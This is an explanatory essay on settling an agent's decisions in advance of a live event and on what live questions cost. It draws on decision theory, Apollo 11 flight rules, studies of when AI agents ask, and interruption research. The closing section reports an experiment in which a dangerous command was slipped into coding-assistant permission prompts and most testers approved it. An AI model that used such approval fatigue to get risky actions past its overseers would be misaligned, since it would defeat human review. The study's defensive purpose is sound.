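# Settling an agent's decisions in advance so that it asks fewer questions during a live event

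## What it means to settle a decision in advance

Settling a decision in advance means that a person chooses, before an event begins, what their agent should do if a given situation comes up during it. The agent then does not have to interrupt the person to ask. But the person chooses knowing less than they will during the event, and the situation may differ slightly from the one they imagined. Decision theorists have studied this problem as choosing a plan, and economists as writing a contract.

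In this invented example, an organiser is putting on a one-day conference for 200 people in a hall and another 500 on a video stream. She will be on stage for six of the day's eight hours, introducing speakers and chairing discussions. Meanwhile, an agent will run the timetable, look after the stream and make small purchases from a £500 budget. An agent is a person or AI system that acts on someone else's behalf. The organiser is the principal, the person the agent acts for and whose decision counts. The conference is a live event, which means it carries on while the agent waits for an answer, and a late answer loses value. If the last speaker of the morning is running over at 12:25 and lunch is at 12:30, an answer at 12:45 is useless.

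On the day, the agent will reach forks, which are points where it could take two or more courses and the principal may care which. If the speaker runs over, the agent could cut him off or let him finish. If the stream drops, it could pay £200 for a backup line or wait for the venue's engineer. If a presenter's laptop fits none of the cables, it could buy an adapter nearby or find her another machine. The organiser has a free evening the week before to go through these forks without hurry, and that evening is the setup stage.

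### Three ways to handle a fork

During setup, the organiser can write, "If a presenter has no adapter, buy one for up to £40." This is a standing instruction with a trigger (no adapter), an action (buy one) and a limit (£40). It pre-authorises the purchase, though the term also covers requiring or forbidding an action. She can instead have the agent ask her a live question on the day, by messaging her phone or passing a note up to the stage. Or she can leave the decision to the agent's discretion and hear about it afterwards.

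In practice, the options mix. Even the adapter instruction lets the agent pick the shop and the model. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999), a survey of why real contracts leave so much out, uses the economist Herbert Simon's definition of authority as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. Here, the £40 limit bounds that set, and the agent has discretion inside it. Many useful instructions settle a fork only partly, as this one does.

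The instruction "ask me first" settles who will make a decision, but not what the decision will be. Like other standing instructions, it has a trigger (say, any purchase above £40) and an action (send the organiser a message). But the organiser still has to weigh the purchase from the stage, with the same interruption as if the agent had decided to ask on its own. The instruction may still be useful, because it stops the agent from spending £300 on its own judgement. But an organiser who judges her preparation by a sheet of forty instructions should not count the twenty-five that amount to "check with me".

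### Look before you leap

In principle, the organiser could try to settle every decision of the day in advance. The classic treatment of this idea is Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, which founded the modern theory of choice under personal probabilities. Savage treated a chain of decisions as one decision. In his example, a man is finishing an omelette, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. "Break it into the bowl" doesn't fully describe an option, because if the egg is rotten he still has to choose what to do about breakfast. A full option covers that case too, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if it is rotten" or "break it into the bowl, and take the family to a restaurant if it is rotten". Once he has chosen a full option, he has nothing left to decide.

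Savage summed up this outlook in the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing a bridge when one comes to it. He thought there was truth in both. Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would have a person choose one policy for the rest of their life, down to the smallest detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the work is far beyond what a human being can do. He thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way, and a conference with a stream and a lunch is much more complicated than a picnic.

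Savage still accepted the proverb "look before you leap." He took "cross that bridge when you come to it" to mean ignoring most of the world until what remains is small enough for looking before leaping to work. The organiser who reads a note at 12:25 about the overrunning speaker also plans, by considering what happens to lunch if he goes on and what the agent should do if he ignores the signal to stop. Her plan covers ten minutes, whereas the one made during setup had to cover eight hours. Savage admitted that he could give no rule for choosing these small worlds and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

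The economist Ken Binmore builds on this passage in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), where he calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if it has bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) describes the work a small world requires. For every course that events might follow, the person asks what she would believe after living through it. Her answers will probably clash, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. If she finishes, no event can surprise her, and later learning only tells her which of her prepared answers applies. A complete set of standing instructions would work the same way, because the organiser would have done all the thinking and the agent would only have to find the right line. When something happens in a large world that she never considered, Binmore argues,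 she would be foolish not to think again, and she may have to revise her list of what is possible as well as her view of how likely each item is.

Savage thought planning a whole game of chess was beyond anyone's power, while Binmore remarks that a game is a small world almost by definition. They seem to have different obstacles in mind. The rules of chess determine every position that can arise, but nobody can work through them all. A picnic has no such rules, so nobody could list everything that might happen, however patient they were. A second evening spent on setup would therefore help the organiser with decisions that resemble chess, but might do very little for those that resemble a picnic. Her event involves both kinds. Each of the eight sessions can start late, run over or fall through, but she can't list everything that might happen with 200 people in a rented hall.

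### Why a complete plan can lose nothing

In a small world, planning everything beforehand does not make the decisions any worse. A decision tree with two branches shows why.

Suppose the last speaker of the morning needs ten more minutes, and the caterer may or may not be able to hold lunch that long. At the setup stage, the organiser puts the chance that the caterer can at 70%. The agent can let the speaker finish or cut him off, and the organiser scores each outcome out of ten. If lunch can wait, letting the speaker finish scores 10 and cutting him off scores 6. If lunch cannot wait, letting him finish scores 2, because 200 people get cold food, and cutting him off scores 7. A complete plan names an action for each of the two cases, so there are four possible plans.

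| Plan | Lunch can wait (70%) | Lunch cannot wait (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let him finish either way | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Cut him off either way | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Let him finish if lunch can wait, otherwise cut him off | 10 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Cut him off if lunch can wait, otherwise let him finish | 6 | 2 | 4.8 |

Suppose the organiser writes nothing down and decides on the day, after the agent has spoken to the caterer. If lunch can wait, she chooses the option that scores 10 over the one that scores 6. If it can't, she chooses the one that scores 7 over the one that scores 2. A week before the event, her expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, the same as the best plan's.

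This is no accident of the numbers. Write *p* for the chance that lunch can wait, *a* for the action the plan names in that case, and *b* for the action it names in the other. The plan's expected score is then

*p* × (score of *a* if lunch can wait) + (1 − *p*) × (score of *b* if it cannot).

The action *a* appears only in the first term and *b* only in the second, so the organiser gets the highest total by picking the best action for each branch, which is the one she would pick on arriving there. These choices don't depend on the 70% forecast, so the third plan would still be the best of the four even if she were badly wrong about the caterer. An organiser who writes a flat rule does depend on the forecast, because "let him finish" beats "cut him off" only if the chance that lunch can wait is above five in nine, or about 56%.

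Decision theorists say a solution is in normal form if it fixes the action for every eventuality at the start, and in extensive form if it leaves each action open until the person reaches the point of choice (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011, *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*). Huntley and Troffaes give the example of a walker in the Lake District who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast and can take a waterproof or leave it at home. One normal-form plan is to buy the paper and take the waterproof only if the forecast is for rain. The two forms are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility, a result Huntley and Troffaes credit to Raiffa and Schlaifer.

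Under other ways of choosing, the plan made in advance can differ from the choice made on the day. Suppose that cutting the speaker off when lunch can wait scored 8 instead of 6, and that the organiser ranks plans by their worst outcome. "Cut him off either way" and the plan that depends on the caterer now both have a worst score of 7, so she has no reason to prefer one and may well write down the first. Yet if she were told on the day that lunch can wait, she would let him finish, which scores 10 rather than 8. Huntley and Troffaes also assume that what happens does not depend on what the person has decided, which would fail if somebody else could see the instruction and act on it.

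The comparison so far assumes that reaching the organiser on stage has no downside. Any downside would make the written plan better than the live question. The comparison also assumes that writing the plan takes no effort, that the agent can tell which branch of the tree it is in, and that the tree has no missing branches.

### Where the plan falls short

Tirole lists three reasons economists usually give for why contracts stay incomplete: the parties cannot foresee every contingency, describing them all would cost too much, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. He adds that most economists see some merit in this "hand-waving" but few are comfortable with it. The organiser faces similar difficulties, except that it is the agent, rather than a court, that may be unable to verify what happened.

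Writing out decisions in advance takes effort, and the number of possible plans grows quickly. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) points out that if every path through a decision tree contains at least *n* points of choice with two or more options each, there are at least 2ⁿ complete plans, and often far more. Ten such choices already give at least 1,024. The organiser has less work than this number suggests, because she can compare actions branch by branch, as with the lunch, and unrelated choices need only one instruction each. A missing adapter, for example, does not change what to do about an overrun. But money spent on adapters does change what is left for the backup line, and each link of that sort multiplies the cases she has to write out. She also has to think of each case before she can write it. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*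 (Tirole, 2008) models this effort, and in the model people rationally stop thinking before they have covered everything. Whether a choice is worth settling in advance depends on how the effort of doing so compares with the drawbacks of leaving it open.

Some facts are hard to write into a trigger. The organiser might want the speaker to finish if the audience is gripped and to stop if it is only being polite. She could tell which at a glance, but she may be unable to describe the difference in terms the agent could apply from a desk at the back. In the lunch example, an agent that cannot tell the branches apart can follow only the two flat rules, and the best expected score falls from 9.1 to 7.6. The 1.5-point difference is the value of information, meaning how much better the expected outcome is when a fact is known before choosing. The agent can recover part of it by using a rough substitute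 for the fact. If it asks a catering assistant who is right four times in five, whichever branch is true, and acts on the answer, the expected score is about 8.2. The walker's newspaper is also a substitute, since the trigger for taking the waterproof is a forecast of rain rather than the rain itself.

There are also cases that nobody foresees. The organiser may not need to foresee a case in detail if she knows what is at stake, and Tirole defends a version of this idea. In his example, a research unit is contracted to invent something that nobody can describe beforehand. The unit describes its invention once it exists, and the buyer then accepts it at a price fixed in advance or turns it down. If the two sides cannot renegotiate, they do as well as if they had been able to describe the invention from the start. The organiser can use part of this idea. The instruction "Buy whatever will bring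 the sound back, up to £80" specifies a result, so she need not guess which box will fail, although she must have thought of losing the sound in the first place. The buyer's later choice to accept or refuse is less useful to her, because it is the kind of live question she was trying to avoid.

Savage's account of how a small world relates to a larger one helps to separate two ways that instructions settled in advance can fail. A person can leave out some possibilities, which Savage thought reasonable when they seem virtually impossible, or keep them all but ignore some differences between them, which is how he defined a small world in the technical part of his book. Leaving out a possibility creates a gap, a case that no standing instruction covers. For example, a television crew arrives and asks to film, but the organiser's sheet doesn't mention cameras. Ignoring a difference leads to a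 misfire, in which an instruction applies to a case it was not meant for. Suppose the instruction is to cut off a speaker who is past his time when lunch cannot wait. It would still apply if someone in the third row had collapsed and the speaker was keeping the room calm until help came.

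## Listing the decisions that may come up

The organiser can write a standing instruction only for a decision she has thought of, so she begins her evening of setup by listing the decisions that may come up. If she writes down whatever comes to mind, the list will mostly contain problems she was already worried about. NASA's flight controllers were more methodical before the Apollo missions to the Moon, and much of what they did would work for a conference.

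### NASA's flight rules

Apollo's controllers and astronauts worked from flight mission rules, which *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes as agreements on what to do when a flight departs from its plan. NASA managers, crews, controllers and the spacecraft's manufacturers all contributed to them. Some rules covered a single failure, such as the loss of a radio link. Others set the conditions for go/no-go points, where controllers decided whether to commit the crew to the next phase of the mission. The rules also settled who had the authority to act, since some failures would leave no time to discuss it.

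The work began about two years before the first launch of a new programme. Planners went through the ways equipment could fail, on board and on the ground, and worked out how each failure would affect the mission. They designed away the problems they could and wrote rules for the rest. About six months before a launch, specialists drafted the detailed rules, drawing on earlier flights, ground tests and simulations. In the last 90 days, crews and controllers tested the rules in simulated flights, and kept rewriting and retesting the bad ones until lift-off. They often found that nobody could follow a rule as written, because there was too little time or the data would not arrive.

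One of the rules for Apollo 11, the first landing, came from a timeline of which way the lander would point at each moment. Planners saw from it that for some landing sites the ground would lose telemetry (readings sent by radio) between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The manufacturer offered to change the lander, but the programme office refused because of weight, schedule and cost. The astronauts thought a voice link would be enough, but the controllers wanted telemetry the whole way down and asked for the lander to turn so that its antenna pointed better. Simulations persuaded everyone that constant telemetry was not essential, as long as the controllers had enough data each time they had to decide whether to continue. Under the final rule, the crew would abort if telemetry failed early in the powered descent, but carry on to touchdown if it failed near the end.

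Keyser reports that across the Apollo programme, controllers had already analysed about 80% of the problems that arose in flight and written down a response. They solved the rest on the spot with the same reasoning. He doesn't explain how he counted, and he was writing for NASA about NASA's own work, so the figure is rough. Even so, teams that spent months on their lists missed about one in five of the problems that arose. An organiser with one evening will probably miss more, though there are ways to estimate how many.

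### The Apollo 11 program alarms

A few weeks before the Apollo 11 landing, a rehearsal exposed a decision that the controllers had missed, according to a 1999 NASA oral history interview with Gene Kranz, the flight director for the landing. Dick Koos ran the simulations and chose which faults to inject. Late on the final day of training, midway through a simulated descent, the lander's computer displayed a series of program alarms that the team had never seen or studied. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, decided that they had to abort. Kranz was furious with Koos, because Kranz had wanted to practise landing and expected the last runs to build confidence. The team went into the debriefing believing it had done everything right.

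Koos told the team that they should not have aborted. He said they should have checked whether the guidance and navigation still worked and the jets still fired, and ignored the alarms unless something else was wrong. The team told him he was "full of baloney", but Kranz ordered Bales to write a set of rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales rang Kranz late that night to say that Koos had been right. The next day the team trained on various combinations of alarms. Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* reports that this training lasted four hours and identifies the simulated alarm as a 1201.

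Jack Garman, a 25-year-old engineer who supported Bales from a back room, wrote the list by hand. In Hack the Moon's online profile *Jack Garman*, he recalls Kranz telling them to write down every computer alarm that could possibly occur.

During the real landing, on 20 July 1969, the first alarm came about five minutes after the lander's engine lit, as NASA's director of flight operations, Chris Kraft, recalls in American Spacecraft's *This Is Mission Control*. It was a 1202, which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin had never seen in training, according to NASA's *Apollo Era Hero John “Jack” Garman Dies*, and they asked the ground what it meant. Bales turned to Garman, who knew from his list that the computer was temporarily overloaded and that the landing could go on. More alarms followed, including one with a different code, 1201. In *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms,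 Dies*, Garman recalls yelling "Same type!" and hearing Bales and then Charlie Duke, the astronaut who spoke to the crew, repeat it. In Spacelog's transcript of the landing, Duke names the alarm and tells the crew that they are "GO" in the same transmission.

Nobody had foreseen the cause of the alarms. Adler (1998), who helped program the lander's computer at an MIT laboratory, explains it in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*. The switches for the rendezvous radar, which tracked the spacecraft waiting in orbit, were in the wrong configuration, so the computer kept scheduling jobs to process radar data that didn't exist. It had seven small blocks of working memory for such jobs and five larger ones. It raised a 1202 alarm when a job needed a small block and none was free, and a 1201 when a job needed a larger one and none was free. Each time, the computer restarted, resumed steering the engine and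 running the crew's display, and dropped the useless radar jobs. Its designers had intended its memory never to fill up during a mission, according to Discover's *Apollo 11's 1202 Alarm Explained*.

Garman's list worked anyway because he had arranged it by alarm code, which the controllers could see without knowing the cause. A list of causes would have needed an entry for radar switches, which nobody had thought to write. The organiser can likewise list "the stream has been dark for two minutes", which covers a dead router, a loose cable and coffee spilled in the mixing desk. However, one symptom may have causes that call for different responses. Koos's advice partly deals with this by pairing the alarm with a check on whatever the landing still needed.

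The list also depended on earlier testing. Adler says the controllers knew the landing could continue because MIT had tested the restart extensively. Without those tests, writing "continue" beside 1202 would have been a guess. The episode is famous partly because it ended well, and it can't show how often such lists help.

### A list for the conference

The organiser can use the same methods on a smaller scale. Unlike Apollo's planners, the organiser can also ask the agent which decisions may come up.

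She starts with the timetable. For each entry, she asks what the agent would do if it started late, ran over or didn't happen, and what people, equipment, money or permission the agent would need then. Her list now includes what to do when a speaker overruns or hasn't turned up.

Then she reads the messages from last year's conference. Every question that a helper sent her involves a decision that has come up at least once. She also reads the receipts and complaints, because they show choices that helpers made without asking her. For example, one helper bought three adapters, and another let in a dozen people without tickets, which annoyed those who had paid. These records cover only what happened last year, so if that conference had no video stream, they contain no stream failures.

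For the rehearsal, she asks a colleague to choose the faults and keep them secret, because she would tend to test the problems already on her sheet. The colleague cuts the stream, which everyone expected, and later mutes only its sound. The hall can still hear the speaker but 500 people online can't, which raises the question of whether the agent should stop the talk while it finds the fault. The organiser had thought about losing the stream, but not about making one audience wait for the other. The rehearsal also shows whether the agent has time to act on an answer. For example, a backup line that takes fifteen minutes to connect is no use in the last ten minutes of a talk.

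Finally, the agent writes out its own plan for the day, step by step, and marks each point where it would need an answer from her. One step reads "17:30, upload the recordings". The agent can't tell whether she wants them open to the public or only to people who bought tickets.

| What the agent notices | Courses open to it | How she found the fork |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker is past his time and lunch is due | Cut him off, or let him finish | Timetable |
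| A speaker is missing ten minutes before her session | Swap two sessions, start late, or fill the time with discussion | Timetable |
| A presenter's laptop fits none of the cables | Buy an adapter, or find another machine | Last year's records |
| Someone without a ticket is at the door and there are free seats | Let them in, charge them, or turn them away | Last year's records |
| The stream has been dark for two minutes | Pay £200 for a backup line, or wait for the engineer | Rehearsal |
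| The stream has a picture but no sound | Stop the talk, or let it run while online viewers wait | Rehearsal |
| The recordings are ready to upload | Publish them to everyone, or only to ticket holders | The agent's plan |
| A speaker asks for his talk to stay offline | Cut the stream for that session, or refuse | The agent's plan |

She can also remove the need for some decisions, as Apollo's planners did when they changed a design instead of writing a rule. For example, packing a box of adapters the night before takes the laptop off the list. Listing a decision doesn't commit her to settling it in advance, so she can consider separately which of the remaining ones are worth settling.

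### How long an answer stays useful

The agent needs some of these answers well before the decision comes up. For example, if the recordings are to be public, the agent has to ask each speaker for permission, ideally before they leave. An answer at 17:30 would come too late for most of them.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in AI agents doing computer tasks. The researchers used 84 tasks from three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), each with a piece of the instructions missing. The missing piece could be the goal (what the agent should produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule the result must obey) or some background knowledge. In some runs, the agent had full instructions from the start, and in others it never got the missing piece. In the rest, the researchers supplied the piece partway through,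 at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent typically took with full instructions. The agent could not ask for it sooner, so the experiment measured the value of the answer rather than the agent's skill at asking.

They ran over 6,000 trials with four AI models. Each score below is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short jobs with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

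| Missing piece | Given at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

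On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned its goal 10% of the way through the task did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. Learning it at 70% made no difference. In one task the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without further guidance the agents produced JSON. Agents told at 10% that the user meant CSV, a plainer table format, used it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard several steps and start again, and by 90% all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

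Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. Write *V*(0) for the value of having the answer at the start, *V*(*t*) for its value at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) for commitment, the share of the work that the agent has already done in a way that depends on the answer. Then

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

Suppose publishing all eight recordings is worth 8 points to the organiser, and the agent should ask each speaker's permission before they leave. If five have gone home unasked, *C* is 5/8 and the organiser's answer is worth at most 3 points. This bound assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done, but in practice emailing the five speakers afterwards may recover some of the loss. Gulati and colleagues define *C* as a share of the actions taken so far, but that would make *C* equal 1 as soon as the first speaker left unasked. It makes more sense as a share of the whole job,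 which also fits their claim that commitment grows at different speeds for different kinds of answer.

They expected a missing goal to lose its value quickly, because every later step builds on it, and a missing input to lose its value slowly, because an agent can often find the data by looking around. They conclude that a missing input is worth supplying until about halfway through the task, but the evidence for this is thin. Supplying the input at 30% or 50% raised success on MCP-Atlas from 0.33 to 0.36, a difference of about one case among the 28 pairings of task and model. By 10%, the input had also lost a larger share of its starting value than the goal had. In their significance test, a late input didn't reliably help at any point. Late goals and constraints helped up to 30%, but only in tasks that were bound to fail without the missing information.

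On another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office jobs, it made no clear difference when agents were told the goal, perhaps because even agents with full instructions succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Gulati and colleagues say in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, late answers about goals and constraints were still clearly better than no answer. An organiser who realises at lunchtime that she forgot to tell the agent something should therefore still do so.

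The agent may not raise the matter in time on its own. In a further 300 sessions on the office jobs, the researchers let three models ask questions. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so these sessions did not test unprompted asking. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. All three models are from the late 2025 generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

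The JSON example suggests that an agent may not notice it has made a choice when it falls back on a usual format, so it won't ask about it. Instead of saying "tell me if you have any questions", the organiser would do better to have the agent write down, beside each step of its plan, what it will assume if she gives no answer. She can then easily correct an entry like "Upload the recordings (assuming public)" a week before the event.

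### Which questions belong at setup

In Gulati and colleagues' tasks, the user knew the missing answer from the start, and nothing else changed while the agent worked. At a conference, some answers don't exist until the day. The results from those tasks therefore support asking early about what the organiser already knows or can decide now.

That covers what she wants from the event and the limits she places on it. Who may watch the recordings and whether a speaker can keep his talk offline are best decided at setup, since both change what the agent should tell speakers when they arrive. She can also decide then whether people without tickets may take empty seats, and whether the audience in the hall takes priority over the audience online. She can settle all of this in advance because none of it depends on how the morning goes.

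Questions about where things are can usually wait. The agent can look up the nearest electronics shop or ask the venue for its engineer's number, though it should do so before the first session in case the stream fails.

Whether to let a session overrun into lunch depends on the caterer's answer, which nobody has a week ahead. The organiser can still settle this at setup by leaving the agent an instruction for each answer the caterer might give, provided the agent can reach the caterer in time. If the decision depends on how gripped the audience is, the agent has to wait until 12:25 to ask.

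## What a question costs during a live event

At 12:25, the agent messages the organiser to ask whether the speaker may finish. The message takes ten seconds to write, but she may not see it until lunch has gone cold. She may see it at once and lose track of the discussion she is chairing. Or she may tap "yes" without taking in what she has agreed to.

Call the cost of one live question *k*. It measures how far the outcome falls short of what an instant, well-considered and effortless answer would have brought, in points on the same scale as the lunch decision:

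*k* = *D* + *I* + *E*

*D* is the loss while the agent waits, *I* is the loss to whatever the organiser was doing when the question arrived, and *E* is the expected loss from a hurried or careless answer. She needs at least a rough value for *k* to judge whether settling a decision beforehand is worth the effort.

### Waiting for an answer

The organiser is on stage for six of the day's eight hours, so the chance that she is free to reply at a random moment is about one in four. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses a model of someone in her position. Several agents share one person, and each agent lacks one piece of information for its task. Time is divided into periods. In each period the person is free with probability *a*, whatever happened in the period before, and she answers at most one question. While an agent waits, it can work on other parts of its task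 and search old records for the answer, withdrawing the question if it finds one.

With *a* = 0.25 and five-minute periods, a question waits 1/*a* = 4 periods, or 20 minutes, on average, counting the period in which she answers it. If two questions are waiting, she answers the second after 8 periods, or 40 minutes, on average. Some waits are much longer than the average. A single question has a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance of still being unanswered after 20 minutes, because that happens whenever she is busy four periods in a row.

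Suppose two agents can do nothing until the same person answers their questions, and she takes an expected 4 periods per answer. One agent loses 3 points per period of delay and the other loses 1. If she answers the more urgent question first, the expected total loss is 3 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 20 points. In the reverse order it is 1 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. If each agent had its own person to ask, the total would be 16, so sharing her adds 4 points to the loss even in the better order.

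In this model, each extra period of delay adds the same loss, but at a live event the loss often comes all at once. Suppose the organiser's view of the audience would improve the lunch decision by 1.5 points if it reached the agent by 12:30. The agent has one five-minute period to get it, so it succeeds one time in four and the question gains 0.375 points on average. The other 1.125 points are *D*. The speaker carries on talking while the agent waits, so a late answer has the same result as a decision to let him finish.

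The assumption that she is free or busy at random fits a conference badly. If she chairs a 45-minute session and then has a 15-minute break, she is free a quarter of the time, as before. But a question that arrives as the session starts must wait at least 45 minutes, and during the break she can answer three questions in a row, one in each five-minute period. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest having questions ready when such a break begins. The agent should therefore save questions that can wait for the break, when the second on its list will wait hardly any longer than the first.

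### When to ask, and which question comes first

Gulati and colleagues found that some answers lose value as an agent commits to a course of action. Wang and colleagues add another reason to ask early: waiting does less harm while the agent has something else to do.

Suppose the agent has to put up a sign for the afternoon workshop and doesn't know which room the organiser wants. There is an even chance that the answer is in last month's emails, and one search will show whether it is. In a numerical example that Wang and colleagues use, the person is free half the time. Each period of delay costs 1 point, sending her a question costs 1, taking up her time for an answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The same assumptions give these expected totals:

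| The agent's other work | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if she is busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth, such as testing the microphones | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has microphones to test, it should ask its question at once and test them while it waits, because searching the emails for the answer would take time it needs for the microphones. If it has nothing else to do, it would be idle while it waited, so it should search the emails before asking.

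The advantage of asking at once is only 0.05 points, and it disappears if the penalty for sending a question is 1.1 points instead of 1. Asking at once also raises the chance that the organiser has to answer from 50% to 75%. She may well decide that the small gain doesn't justify the extra interruptions while she is on stage. Still, the direction of the effect is fairly general. In at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried with repeated searches, extra work made it optimal to rely on the person more often.

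If several questions are waiting, the obvious approach is to give each a score for urgency and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone can always pick the right one. Their counterexample has three questions, which could come from three helpers at the conference:

- **A** is where the spare microphone is. Delay costs 4 points a period, and there is a 75% chance that the helper can find the answer in the venue's emails.
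- **B** is whether a photographer may come on stage. Delay costs 1 point, and the emails have a 10% chance of containing the answer.
- **C** is whom to thank at the close. Delay costs 0.5 points, and only the organiser knows.

The organiser is free in every period but can still answer only one question at a time. The expected total costs are:

| Questions waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
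|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

When only A and B are waiting, she should deal with the microphone (A) first, since the photographer (B) can wait. Once C arrives, she should answer the photographer first, because the other helper will probably find the microphone without her, which leaves her free for C in the next period. A and B are the same in both cases, so fixed scores can't produce both orders. Ignoring this makes little difference here. Putting B first when only two questions are waiting raises the total by less than 1%, and putting A first when all three are waiting raises it by about 4%.

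Wang and colleagues also propose a rule of their own, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. They tested it on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, where it reduced average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules:

| Common rule | Average saving from the new rule |
|---|---|
| Never search, and always ask the most urgent question next | 18.2% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 30.6% |
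| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 28.7% |

Little of this saving comes from coordinating the questions. A simpler rule, which weighs searching against asking but treats each task as if it had its own person, averaged only 1.2% above the lowest possible cost. Coordination matters more when many tasks share one person. With 48 tasks, the new rule saved 12.1% compared with the simpler one. Always asking was 6.3% above the lowest possible cost when the person was always free, but 60.1% above it when she was free a quarter of the time, as the organiser is.

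In a smaller test, AI agents chose suppliers while a script simulated the person. When the person was rarely free and searching was cheap, the new rule cost 27.2% less than always asking. It cost no less when the person was always free and searching was expensive. Results varied widely between the ten groups of tasks in each setting.

All these savings depend on the generous assumptions that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the software managing the agents knows the relevant probabilities. Another assumption is that an agent never acts on a guess, though the organiser's agent often could. The savings therefore show how to choose between asking and searching, but not when the agent should use its own discretion.

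### What an interruption does to the organiser

If the organiser does see the message straight away, she has to read it, think about it and then return to the discussion. Psychologists study such interruptions by giving people a sequence of steps, interrupting them and checking whether they resume at the right place.

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeated a seven-step routine, using the word UNRAVEL to remember the order. About every six steps, they were interrupted and had to type a few characters before going on. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which students took the wrong step next, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. The students made no more mistakes than usual in carrying out a step, which suggests that they had lost their place rather than their general concentration.

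Radović (2026) and three colleagues found the same kind of error in a five-step routine, this time with 89 students. They also varied the number of interruptions, each of which lasted about seven seconds. These are the results for the groups with the fewest and the most:

| Interruptions in the session | Wrong step after an interruption | Time for the step after an interruption | Time for a step in an uninterrupted round |
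|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13.7% | 2.34 s | 1.05 s |
| 214 | 4.0% | 1.68 s | 1.46 s |

In rounds without interruptions, both groups took the wrong step less than 1% of the time. Students with 214 interruptions recovered from each one faster and more accurately, but they were also 39% slower when nothing interrupted them. Radović's team suggests that they were preparing for the next interruption. An organiser who expects her phone to buzz may likewise be less absorbed in the discussion even when it doesn't. That part of *I* depends on how many questions she expects, so it can't be assigned to any single question. The two groups with 72 interruptions did not slow down in this way, so a few messages spread over a day would probably not have this effect.

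Earlier experiments on frequent interruptions had conflicting results. Radović's team cites Speier and colleagues, who found in 1999 that people solving business problems were slower and made more errors with twelve interruptions per problem than with four. Monk found in 2004 that people resumed faster and more accurately when interruptions came every ten seconds instead of every thirty. The findings may be compatible, because Speier's team timed the whole problem and Monk measured what happened just after each interruption.

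The timing of an interruption also matters. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* reports an experiment in which people lost 639 milliseconds when interrupted before the third part of a task, but 485 when interrupted before the second. The length of the interruption made no significant difference. A short message may therefore disrupt the organiser about as much as a long one, so the agent would do better to wait for the applause than to send a shorter message during a discussion.

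A second or two of lost time hardly matters at a conference. It could matter more if the organiser loses her place and, for example, skips a speaker's introduction or forgets who was next to ask a question. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* notes that people often forget to go back to the interrupted task. But these experiments used rigid sequences that students had only just learned, whereas someone chairing a discussion can look at her notes or ask the audience where they were. The experiments show that even brief questions can cause errors, but we can't use them to estimate *I* for her.

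### Careless answers

A quick reply can still be a bad one if the organiser hasn't read the question properly. Approval fatigue is the tendency, after approving many requests, to approve more without reading them. AI coding assistants are a good place to observe it, because many ask permission before running a command, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day.

The largest experiment here comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5%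 after 50 or more requests.

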